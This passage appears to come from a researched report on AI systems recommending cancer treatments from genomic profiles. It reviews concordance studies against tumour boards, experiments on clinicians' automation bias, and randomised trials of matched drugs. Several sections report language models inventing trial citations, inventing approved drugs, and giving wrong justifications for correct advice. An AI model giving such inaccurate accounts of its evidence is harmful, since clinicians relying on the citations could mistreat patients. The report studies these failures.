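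Researchers can partly solve the problem by adding a second board. If the second board is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will agree with the first in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The AI, which agrees with the first board in 74% of cases, would then correctly rank above the second board.

### A Japanese system that outscored the boards

National Cancer Center Japan's *Sharing of clinical trial information improves the quality of treatment recommendations* (2023) describes a 2021 study in which researchers in Japan scored an AI system and boards from 27 hospitals against the same model answers. The boards made recommendations for 25 simulated patients, took part in a learning programme about treatments with weak evidence, and then made recommendations for another 25. Their concordance with the model answers rose from 58.7% to 67.9%. The AI system's concordance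 was 80% in the first round and 88% in the second. For treatments with weak evidence, many of them available only in clinical trials, the system matched 81.3% of the model answers and the boards matched 49.1%.

The system, which was not a chatbot, used a database of approved drugs, guidelines and clinical trials, according to Physician's Weekly. It was probably Genomedia's QA Commons, because Bando and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, report that QA Commons matched 84% of the model answers for 50 simulated patients, the average of 80% and 88%.

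The boards may have done worse mainly because they didn't know which trials were open. The learning programme gave them that kind of information, and their recommendations improved. A complete list of trials could benefit patients, but it doesn't show that the software evaluates evidence better than doctors do. The test included only 25 patients, so the system's true concordance in the second round could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. The researchers could evaluate only one company's system in both rounds, so the result may not apply to others.

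Takayuki Yoshino, who led the research, expects AI-powered boards to replace today's boards soon. Stephen Gruber, a doctor who was not involved, told Physician's Weekly that researchers still need data on patients' outcomes. He seems right, because the model answers were only the opinion of a group of experts.

For the next test, Bando and colleagues planned to run QA Commons on 100 real patients and compare its recommendations with those of an expert group called the Academia Assembly. The developer will first load the group's own list of matched drugs and trials into the software, so some of the agreement will be built in. A high score would show that the software applies the list correctly, which matters if hospitals want every board to follow it, but not that the list is right.

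### Giving a language model something to cite

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology* (Benary, Wang et al., 2023) was an early comparison of language models with a human expert. An expert in Berlin and four models (ChatGPT 3, Perplexity, Galactica and BioMedLM) suggested treatments for ten fictional patients, most of whose genetic alterations fell outside existing guidelines. Measured against the expert's list, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. Members of the hospital's expert board preferred the expert's list to two lists compiled from the models' suggestions in 37 of 43 responses.

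However, the models found two useful options that the expert had missed. One was a drug that blocks male hormones, for a patient with salivary gland cancer. Both options counted as mistakes in the F1 score because they were not on the expert's list.

ChatGPT cited 85 trial registration numbers to support its suggestions, but 27 of them did not exist. Perplexity, which searches for documents before it answers, cited 34, and all were real. The researchers later tried GPT-4, which cited 17, including one that did not exist, and reached an F1 score of 0.26.

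Perplexity uses a method called retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Without retrieval, a model answers from its training alone, so one trained before the FDA approved capivasertib could not take the approval into account. To find relevant passages, the software typically converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and picks the passages closest to the question. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* describes answers produced with retrieval as more up to date and easier to explain. Clinicians can open the cited document and check the evidence. But the model may still ignore the documents or use them incorrectly.

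*Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, 2025) reports poor agreement between a model and a board in Tübingen. The team tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that was already old by then, on the board's past cases, with articles retrieved from PubMed, a public index of medical papers. When the team generated each question automatically from the type of cancer and one mutation, board members judged that 32% of the answers matched the board's recommendation and another 16% were plausible alternatives. When a clinician wrote the questions, 25% matched, but 38% were plausible alternatives.

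The share of acceptable answers rose from 47% to 63% while concordance fell. Counting only matches would have made it seem that the clinician's questions worsened the answers. But the main test covered only 20 cancer-mutation pairs, so chance could explain both changes.

Board members judged that 87% of the articles retrieved with the automatic questions were irrelevant, as were 68% of those retrieved with the clinician's questions. The model also lacked facts that the board had. The board chose trastuzumab deruxtecan for a patient with cancer where the oesophagus meets the stomach, partly because the patient had already taken trastuzumab, but the question did not mention this earlier treatment.

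A better source makes AI recommendations more accurate. Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, gave a model a database in which experts record which drugs regulators have approved for which cancers and biomarkers. The system answered 93% of oncologists' real questions correctly. According to Dougherty, in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*, the model was GPT-4o and there were about 100 questions. An earlier version of the study, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, tested how the form of the source affects accuracy, which was 54–69% without retrieval, 73–85% with unstructured text and 91–99% with a structured database.

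The 93% is a score on an easier task than agreeing with a board. Regulators either have or have not approved a drug for a given biomarker, so each question has a correct answer that anyone can look up. The system could tell the oncologist that approved drugs exist for both of the breast cancer patient's mutations, but looking up approvals cannot show which drug is better for a woman with diabetes. When no drug was approved, the model sometimes invented one. Jun then made its answers less creative, which forced it to report that no options were approved. The experts update their database monthly or quarterly, so a new approval could be missing for up to three months.

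### How do newer models compare?

Researchers in India tested AI services on new cases as a national board discussed them, and presented the results in 2026. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they gave the same clinical and genomic data to ChatGPT (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2), Perplexity, Gemini (2.5 Flash and 3 Pro) and DeepSeek. They asked each service twice, and the reviewers did not know which service had produced each answer. In the 80 cases they could compare, agreement with the board ranged from 55% to 88% across services. Depending on the service, 4% to 21% of answers were unusable because the researchers could not extract a result or the two attempts disagreed.

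The comparison focused on which molecular pathway mattered most, so it was less strict than one that required agreement on the drug. For example, the *PIK3CA* drug and capivasertib act on the same pathway, so an AI and a board could agree on the pathway and still choose different drugs.

Concordance was higher when the evidence was stronger. The researchers concluded that the AI models are weakest where doctors most need help. That may be true, but the Japanese boards also matched the model answers much less often when the evidence was weak, so part of the drop may come from uncertainty among the experts and not from the AI.

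Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, tested systems that can plan their own steps, search the web and divide a task among several copies of a model. They used 72 real patients from a clinic in Brazil, with the recorded decisions of the patients' doctors as the main reference. Some of those decisions came from a tumour board. Instead of counting matches, they scored each answer against a list of criteria:

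score = points earned / maximum possible points

Answers lose points for harmful or inappropriate content. The best system used Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 0.594. The test also included GPT-5.5 and several Gemini models, and the most recent models did about equally well. Search tools helped some models but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse.

A score of 0.594 is a share of the available points, not the share of recommendations that were right. Suppose the criteria for the example patient give 10 points for recommending the *PIK3CA* drug and 6 for checking her blood sugar first. An answer that names the drug but omits the check scores 10 / 16, or about 0.63. That is above the best system's average, even though following the advice could harm her. The criteria and scoring are also open to question, because a Gemini model wrote the criteria after it was given the doctors' decisions, and another AI model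 did the scoring.

More recent models did not reliably reproduce boards' decisions either. For *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 611 cases from YouTube recordings of tumour board meetings and held back 184 for testing. Each model received a case summary and the slides, simulated the specialists' discussion and wrote a conclusion. Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the real boards' conclusions most closely, with an average score of 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored lower. An AI model also assigned these scores, and the researchers have not yet checked them against clinicians' judgements. The meetings also covered surgery and radiotherapy, so the result is only indirect evidence about matching drugs to genomes.

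| Study | AI system | Cases | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benary and colleagues | ChatGPT 3 and three others | 10 fictional patients | One expert | F1 of 0.04 to 0.19 |
| National Cancer Center Japan | Database software | 25 simulated patients per round | Expert consensus | 80%, then 88% |
| Berman | Llama-2-7b-chat with PubMed | 20 cancer–mutation pairs | One board | 32% or 25% |
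| Jun and colleagues | GPT-4o with a drug database | About 100 questions | Approved drugs | 93% |
| Indian comparison | ChatGPT 5 to 5.2 and three other services | 80 patients | One board | 55% to 88% |
| Almeida and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 (best) | 72 patients | Doctors' decisions | 0.594 out of 1 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash (best) | 184 patients | Recorded boards | 2.78 out of 5 |

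These results don't show whether AI is improving, because each study used different cases and a different standard. Schmutz and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same four patients in August 2024 and a year later, and its average score rose from 0.50 to 0.88. But their score divides the number of correct recommendations by the total number of recommendations plus one. A model that names only the best drug scores 1 / 2 = 0.5, while one that lists eight acceptable drugs scores 8 / 9 = 0.89. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer lists. None of these studies tested the stronger models that companies have released since.

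### Wrong reasons and false citations

An AI system can make the same recommendation as an expert board but justify it incorrectly. One of the best systems that Almeida and colleagues tested used Gemini 3.5 Flash. An oncologist checked every claim in ten of its answers and found 75 errors. The most common error, a wrong justification for a correct recommendation, occurred 17 times. In another 12 cases, the cited source existed but did not support the claim, while only two references were invented.

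Concordance does not measure such errors, but they matter to a doctor who relies on the explanation. A system that recommends the right drug for the wrong reason may also recommend it for a patient for whom it is wrong. A bad citation can also lead doctors to reject good advice. Members of the Berlin board often said they had dismissed the models' suggestions because the references were poor.

In one of the Augsburg transcripts, ChatGPT 4.0 suggested drugs such as cetuximab for a patient with rectal cancer because of a mutation in the gene *EGFR*. The paper it cited is about an *EGFR* mutation that makes colorectal cancer resistant to cetuximab. A doctor could have caught this by reading the title. Asking the model again would not have helped. Schmutz and colleagues put every case to ChatGPT three times, and its answers were most consistent for this patient, the case on which it performed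 worst.

Invented references have become rarer in some tests but not all. The Indian researchers classed between 36% and 49% of each service's citations as hallucinated, far more than the oncologist found in the Gemini answers. The two teams may have counted differently, and the Gemini system could search PubMed and had a separate copy of the model check its facts. In the test by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best model at answering specialists' individual questions, but it made unsupported claims in 11.8% of its answers overall. The rate was higher on the questions for which a doctor would most want a reliable source, at 23.5% for those about evidence and 31.5% for those about clinical trials.

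People make citation errors too. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* says that Berman's system had high sensitivity and substantially reduced preparation time. Berman's paper reports no time saving and leaves that question to a future study.

Checking an AI's citations can take longer than producing recommendations without AI. In Augsburg, producing recommendations took a median of 15 minutes per patient with ChatGPT, compared with 35 minutes for experts working without it. The oncologist who checked the ten Gemini answers needed an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes for each. The two studies used different systems, and doctors would normally check only the main claims, but the 20 minutes saved is little time for a careful audit.

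### Where concordance is useful

Concordance is most informative where boards rarely disagree. Hospitals can use old cases to find out whether an AI system often misses treatments with strong evidence, a serious fault, before any patient is at risk. They can also compare the system's recommendations with written guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* used German guidelines to assess both ChatGPT and a board on 30 patients. ChatGPT followed the guidelines fully in 21 cases and departed from them in a major way in five. A board's mistakes cannot affect that result, but guidelines rarely cover unusual combinations of mutations.

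When the evidence is weak, it is hard to tell from a mismatch whether the AI or the board is right. Much of what a whole genome adds to a panel has only weak evidence behind it. Most of the studies also began after someone had reduced the patient's profile to a short list. The fictional patients in Berlin had a median of 3.5 alterations, and the Augsburg patients had only small panel tests. High concordance in such studies does not show that an AI system can find the important variants in a whole genome. Concordance also depends on whose board sets the standard, and this was a problem for IBM's Watson for Oncology.

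Researchers could learn more by asking independent experts to judge the cases in which the AI and the board disagree, without telling them which recommendation came from the AI. However, hiding the source is hard. When the Berlin board members rated how likely it was that each list came from AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave the models' lists 7.5 or 8 and the expert's 2.

Experts can also miss the same facts as the AI. The Augsburg board and ChatGPT worked from the same case summaries, which would not have mentioned the example patient's diabetes. If both had recommended the *PIK3CA* drug, the study would have recorded a match.

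## Experiments on whether clinicians catch and correct AI errors

Clinicians are supposed to reject an AI system's bad recommendations without rejecting the good ones, but concordance studies don't test whether they do. Researchers test this by giving clinicians AI advice that is sometimes wrong and seeing what they decide. Most of these experiments are about diagnosis or invented diseases, but one large study used genomic cases.

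### When does a clinician improve on the AI?

Suppose an AI system is right with probability p. When it is right, the clinician makes the right decision with probability a. When it is wrong, the clinician corrects it with probability c. The share of patients who get the right decision is then

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

If an AI is right about 900 of every 1,000 patients and a clinician follows 95% of its right recommendations, the clinician turns the other 45 into wrong decisions. To do better than the AI alone, the clinician must correct more than 45 of its 100 wrong recommendations, so c, the share corrected, must exceed 0.45. A clinician who corrects only 30 makes the right decision for 885 patients, 15 fewer than the AI alone.

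In general, the clinician improves on the AI only if

c > p × (1 − a) / (1 − p)

For a clinician who follows 95% of right advice, this gives:

| The AI is right | Share of its errors the clinician must correct |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | More than 7.5% |
| 80% | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 95% |

A more accurate AI is harder to improve on. Once the AI is right more than about 95% of the time, this clinician would lower overall accuracy even if they corrected every error, because they would also replace some correct recommendations with wrong ones.

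The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some are worse than others. A clinician who turns down several slightly better drugs but stops one dangerous one may still do more good than harm. Also, an oncologist who rejects a wrong drug corrects the error only by then choosing a right one.

### Genomic specialists with and without an AI agent

*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system called ClinGeX helps specialists interpret genomic findings. ClinGeX is a language model with 105 "skills", which are written instructions for single jobs such as applying a guideline, searching a database of variants or running a prediction model. For each request, it selects the relevant skills, plans the steps and carries them out. It then writes a report that lists its sources and main intermediate results so users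 can check them.

The researchers recruited 45 professionals through three medical centres in Shanghai and Hong Kong and assigned each to one of three tasks. Fifteen classified variants, deciding which of 28 standard criteria applied to each variant and how likely it was to cause disease. Another 15 judged which of several candidate variants explained the symptoms of a patient with a rare disease. The last 15, all cancer doctors, recommended the next step for patients with tumours.

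One of the cancer cases was a 66-year-old woman with lung cancer and an *EGFR* mutation. After 46 months on osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, one of her tumours grew and surgeons removed it. The tumour still had the mutation but also a high level of PD-L1, which can be a reason to give immunotherapy. The doctor had to say how to adjust her treatment and then judge four proposals, which included adding immunotherapy and continuing osimertinib alone.

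Each participant assessed nine cases. For three they used their normal databases and websites without AI, for three they could also use the ordinary DeepSeek chatbot, and for three they could use ClinGeX instead. Every case went to three different people, one under each condition. Panels of senior specialists set the reference answers.

| Task | Right without AI | Right with DeepSeek | Right with ClinGeX |
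|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying variants | 10 of 45 (22.2%) | 7 of 45 (15.6%) | 23 of 45 (51.1%) |
| Rare disease | 13 of 45 (28.9%) | 14 of 45 (31.1%) | 26 of 45 (57.8%) |
| Cancer treatment | 14 of 45 (31.1%) | 9 of 45 (20.0%) | 29 of 45 (64.4%) |

The gains with ClinGeX are unlikely to be due to chance. Scores without AI were low partly because marking was strict. In the variant task, for example, missing a single criterion from the reference answer made the whole case wrong.

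With DeepSeek, participants did worse than without AI in two of the three tasks, but the differences were three and five cases and could be due to chance. The way the cancer questions were written may also have put the chatbot at a disadvantage. The researchers had five language models, including DeepSeek-V4, answer draft questions and kept those that were suitably difficult for the models. They then turned some of the models' wrong answers into proposals for the doctors to judge. A doctor who asked DeepSeek about a proposal may therefore have received the same wrong answer back.

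The study shows that people did better with ClinGeX, but not how well they checked it. Zheng and colleagues report the joint accuracy, without saying how often ClinGeX itself was right on these cases or how often participants corrected it. Very different behaviour could produce the same 64% in the cancer task:

| Possible behaviour | ClinGeX right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Joint accuracy |
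|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors accept everything | 64% | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Doctors catch many errors | 50% | 90% | 39% | 64% |
| Doctors reject some good advice and catch no errors | 75% | 86% | 0% | 64% |

One comparison suggests that participants may have rejected some correct classifications from ClinGeX. Working alone on 79 other variants, ClinGeX matched the experts' classifications 89.9% of the time. Participants who used it matched them for 29 of their 45 variants, or 64%. The 45 variants came from hospital patients and may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that participants rejected good advice. Researchers should therefore report the AI's own score on the same cases.

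Participants also estimated that they worked faster with ClinGeX. Their median estimate per case fell from 60 minutes to 15 for classifying variants and from 30 to 15 for rare diseases. It fell from 15 to 11 for cancer treatment, but that difference could be due to chance. Little would be lost if participants had previously spent the 45 minutes saved on each variant searching databases, but they might have used some of that time to notice errors.

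The confidence of cancer doctors who used ClinGeX was a poor guide to which of their answers needed another look. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, doctors were more confident in the right one only about 65% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues then gave ClinGeX to 11 more experienced professionals for a month. These users submitted feedback on 96 analyses from their normal work, although the researchers did not let the results affect any patient's care. They fully adopted ClinGeX's conclusion in 70 analyses, partly adopted it in 21 and rejected it in five. In one analysis, a public database cited a family as evidence about a variant in the gene *LRP6*, but the family carried a different variant. ClinGeX flagged the mismatch, which helped a person avoid an error.

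Users rejected ClinGeX's conclusions in 5 of the 96 analyses, which could mean that it was nearly always right or that users rarely noticed when it was wrong. When the researchers tested ClinGeX on its own, about 28% of its answers differed from the reference. At that rate, it would have been wrong in about 27 of the 96 analyses, and users rejected or changed its conclusions in 26. Without independent answers for those analyses, there is no way to tell whether users caught the errors or changed some good conclusions and accepted some bad ones.

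### Choosing between a trial and a prediction

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested how 32 doctors choose a treatment when an AI recommendation may differ from the result of a randomised trial. The doctors considered 12 versions of a fictional patient, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma. The trial was also invented, and always favoured a treatment called red over one called blue. The doctors first chose a treatment from the trial alone. They chose again after seeing a machine-learning model's predictions for the patient, and a third time after reading how developers had trained and tested the model.

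In half the versions, the man's myeloma had high-risk chromosome changes, and the model predicted that red would not delay the disease any longer than blue. A genomic system might give this sort of advice, in which a feature of the tumour is the reason for thinking that the trial's average result does not apply. In one such version, where the man would have qualified for the trial, 21 of the 32 doctors switched to blue. When the model also predicted more side effects with red, 28 switched.

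These doctors were not necessarily wrong, because a treatment can work on average and still fail in patients with a particular chromosome change. The researchers invented all the data, so neither choice was correct. But it is worrying that the doctors switched before they knew anything about how well the model worked. In another version, the man was too frail to have qualified for the trial. After seeing the prediction, 23 doctors switched to blue, and only three changed their choice again when they learned that the model had not been trained on patients like him.

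The doctors' confidence rose when they read that the model had learned from similar patients, but most could not later describe how developers had tested it. The FDA recommends that developers give doctors this kind of information, but here it seems to have reassured the doctors more than it informed them. Specialists might have read it more critically, but only three participants were fully qualified blood cancer specialists, and half were internal medicine trainees. In addition, 89% of the doctors invited did not take part.

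Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Human-AI Interaction in Dynamic Decision-Making for Precision Oncology*, studied AI advice on radiotherapy doses for lung and liver cancer. Thirteen radiation oncologists and trainees made 144 decisions on whether to change a patient's dose partway through treatment. They first decided on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their decision. They revised 75 of the 144 decisions, usually towards the AI's dose, and the doctors' decisions became more alike.

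Some participants changed every lung cancer decision after seeing the AI's advice, and two changed none. Nobody knows which doses were right, because each patient had received only one, so the study can't separate good use of the advice from automation bias. It also provides little evidence about genomics. The researchers say the model uses "multi-omics" features, but in radiotherapy research that term often includes measurements from scans, and the doctors were choosing a dose rather than matching a drug to a mutation.

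### Advice with deliberate errors

Researchers can plant errors in AI advice to see what clinicians do when they don't know the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with other sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

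NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They named the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, while the others did so in 90.5%.

These last two figures give a rough estimate of c. If the physicians with flawed advice matched the others on the three cases without errors, getting 90.5% right, they must have got about 62% of the cases with errors right to average 76.1% over all six. That puts c at about 0.62, higher than the 0.45 in the earlier example, but a is lower, at 0.905 instead of 0.95. With these values, physicians would improve on an AI that was right less than about 87% of the time and do worse than a more accurate one. The estimates of a and c both include cases in which the physician never looked at the advice. The trial also had no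 group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Ignoring good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access made little use of advice that was better than their own judgement.

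*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians tell good AI advice from bad. In the study, 457 US clinicians judged why fictional patients had trouble breathing. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps of what had influenced the model, often parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

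A simple explanation may make wrong advice more persuasive. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Clinicians chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation than when they saw no recommendation.

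### Can doctors learn from their own patients that the AI is wrong?

Some errors become visible only after doctors have treated many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 fictional patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 who were not. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

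| | Drug that works (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Other patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, others | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

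With the drug that worked, the false labels did harm. On average, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because physicians treated fewer of the others. Physicians who trusted the AI more, or thought more highly of AI in general, were no more influenced by the labels, so hospitals could not solve the problem by choosing sceptics to do the checking.

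The physicians' mistake about the drug that worked is partly excusable. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, recovery rates can easily differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance, so a physician who trusted the labels at the start had little reason to stop trusting them. The mistake about the useless drug is harder to excuse, because physicians left about 25 patients untreated and roughly 18 of them recovered anyway, the same rate as among the treated patients.

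Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been sensible, because the participants knew nothing else about the disease and might have assumed that someone had tested the system. They recruited participants through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors. Even so, the task resembles using a tool such as HRD-Fuse, which predicts who will respond to platinum chemotherapy. If doctors give a drug mainly to predicted responders, they learn little about how well it works in everyone else and may never discover from their own experience that a prediction was wrong.

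### What carries over to genomic advice?

Clinicians probably also tend to follow wrong AI advice when it is based on genomic profiles, because this tendency appeared in tasks as different as reading X-rays and choosing antidepressants, and in physicians whose training had covered the weaknesses of language models. They may also find genomic advice harder to correct, because an oncologist may have no opinion of their own about a rare combination of mutations, while a physician who reads about a patient's symptoms can form an opinion about the diagnosis without AI.

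An oncologist who recognised every wrong recommendation but then relied on their own judgement would still fall short of the c of 0.45 needed with a 90% accurate AI. Cancer doctors in the ClinGeX study were right in 31% of cases without AI, so c would be about 0.31, or lower if the AI tends to fail on the hardest cases. Bringing the case to a molecular tumour board might raise c, but it would also use up much of the time that the AI saved.

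How often clinicians catch a genomic error will also depend on the kind of error. For the breast cancer patient with *PIK3CA* and *PTEN* mutations, a system could go wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | What the oncologist needs to notice it | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her diabetes | Her medical history | The 44-physician diagnosis trial |
| Cites a trial that doesn't support the drug | Time to read the trial | None of those above |
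| Wrongly predicts that the drug will work | Results from many similar patients | Vinas and colleagues |
| Leaves out capivasertib | Knowledge that the drug exists | None of those above |

The oncologist is well placed to catch the error about diabetes, because the patient's history is familiar and checking it requires no genomics. Leaving out capivasertib is an error of omission, which the FDA warns about, and is probably the hardest to catch because nothing in the recommendation looks wrong. In the experiments with planted errors, clinicians could at least read and question the wrong statements.

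It also isn't known whether written explanations help more than heatmaps. Unlike a heatmap, a language model's explanation can cite sources for the clinician to look up. But checking citations thoroughly is slow, as Almeida and colleagues showed, so clinicians may check very few.

These experiments also did not test what happens after months of use. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong. A clinician who sees 19 good recommendations for every bad one may stop looking closely, or may learn the system's typical mistakes and get better at spotting them. Clinicians could be more careful with real patients, but they also have less time in a clinic than in an experiment.

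Researchers could answer much of this by adding genomic recommendations with planted errors to the ClinGeX study. If 45 oncologists each assessed three of them, there would be 135 chances to see whether an oncologist corrected an error. That would be enough to estimate c to within about 10 percentage points, though somewhat less precisely because answers from the same oncologist tend to be similar. Researchers could measure a by also giving the same oncologists correct recommendations.

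### Warning clinicians about doubtful advice

Several interventions try to make clinicians check more carefully where the AI is most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians who had AI training. The physicians diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but three of its six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians randomly assigned to the intervention also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

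Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. They saw the benchmark result and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show whether one or both made the difference.

The traffic light might work less well for genomic advice. Other models can often detect an error that a researcher has inserted, because they would not have made it themselves. They may be worse at detecting errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, since models trained on much the same papers tend to share some gaps and mistakes. If their training data on *PTEN* all predated the approval of capivasertib, they might all give a green light to a recommendation that omits the drug, which would give the physician more reason to trust the error.

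An AI system can also display its uncertainty. Niraula and colleagues showed every participant the uncertainty of each recommended dose, so their study can't establish whether this helped. Uncertainty warnings are useful only if the recommendations they flag are wrong more often than the others. A hospital can test this on past cases, at least those where experts agree on the right answer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

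Clinicians could also commit to a decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

Earlier experiments on laypeople suggest the same. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking them to decide first or to wait for the answer. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they only got an explanation, but they tended to dislike the designs that helped most. If oncologists react the same way, hospitals may struggle to keep them using such a system.

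Deciding first is also less practical for a whole genome. Participants in the ClinGeX study took about an hour to classify one variant without AI, so doing this before every recommendation would remove most of the reason for using the software. Their first answers were usually wrong, and a clinician who has committed to a wrong answer may reject good advice. In the formula, deciding first could raise c and lower a.

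A more realistic version would ask clinicians to write down only what they know best before they open the recommendation. The breast cancer patient's oncologist could note her diabetes, her earlier treatments and any side effects she wants to avoid, then compare the advice with these notes without first having to interpret the patient's genome. The experiments described here did not test this.

### Adding a second reviewer

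Hospitals could have two clinicians review each recommendation, but whether this helps depends on how they settle disagreements. Suppose each reviewer follows 95% of right advice and corrects 40% of wrong advice, and their mistakes are independent. If either can override the AI, they correct 1 − 0.6² = 64% of wrong advice but follow only 0.95² = 90.25% of right advice. If both must agree to override it, they follow 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of right advice but correct only 0.4² = 16% of wrong advice.

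| Joint accuracy | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| One reviewer | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 91.4% | 66.3% |

Letting either of two reviewers override the AI gives worse results than having one reviewer when the AI is accurate, but it works best when the AI is less accurate. The AI might be accurate for alterations with strong evidence behind a drug, and less accurate for rare combinations of alterations, on which the boards in Japan often disagreed.

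Two oncologists who read the same report are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If neither knows about capivasertib, the second adds nothing. A pharmacist who checks the patient's other illnesses, or a geneticist who checks the variants, would be more likely than a second oncologist to notice something the first missed.

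## Randomised trials of drugs matched to genomic profiles

Checking an AI system's recommendations protects patients only if the right recommendation would have helped them. Hospital records do not reliably show whether drugs chosen from a genomic profile work better than ordinary treatment, because doctors' reasons for choosing a drug can also affect how the patient fares (confounding by indication). Researchers have therefore run randomised trials, in which they profile tumours, find the patients whose tumours match a drug, and choose at random which of them receive it.

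A randomised trial of matched drugs tests a whole strategy, including the DNA test, the matching method and the drugs on offer, so any of these could cause a failure. The three trials below used written rules or experts to choose the drugs, without AI. All three also used gene panels, so they provide only indirect evidence about whole genomes.

### SHIVA

*Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy* (2015) describes SHIVA, a trial at eight French hospitals. The patients had metastatic cancers of many types, and standard treatment had failed. Researchers biopsied a metastasis and looked for alterations affecting hormone receptors or either of two growth pathways. Fixed rules linked each alteration to one of ten treatments, all already sold in France for other uses. Of 741 patients screened, 293 had an alteration that matched a treatment, and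 195 entered the randomised comparison.

Patients on matched drugs went a median of 2.3 months without progression, compared with 2.0 months for those whose doctors chose the treatment. The hazard ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.19, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit or a modest harm. The researchers concluded that doctors should use targeted drugs outside their approved uses only in trials.

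Many of the matches were based on weak evidence. Some came from laboratory studies, according to Servant, Roméjon and colleagues (2014) in *Bioinformatics for precision medicine in oncology*. One example is the link between *PIK3CA* mutations and drugs that block mTOR, a protein further along the same pathway. About 80% of the patients given matched treatment took a single hormonal drug or a PI3K inhibitor, according to the review *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine*. The result therefore mostly concerns those drugs.

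### Why patients are poor controls for themselves

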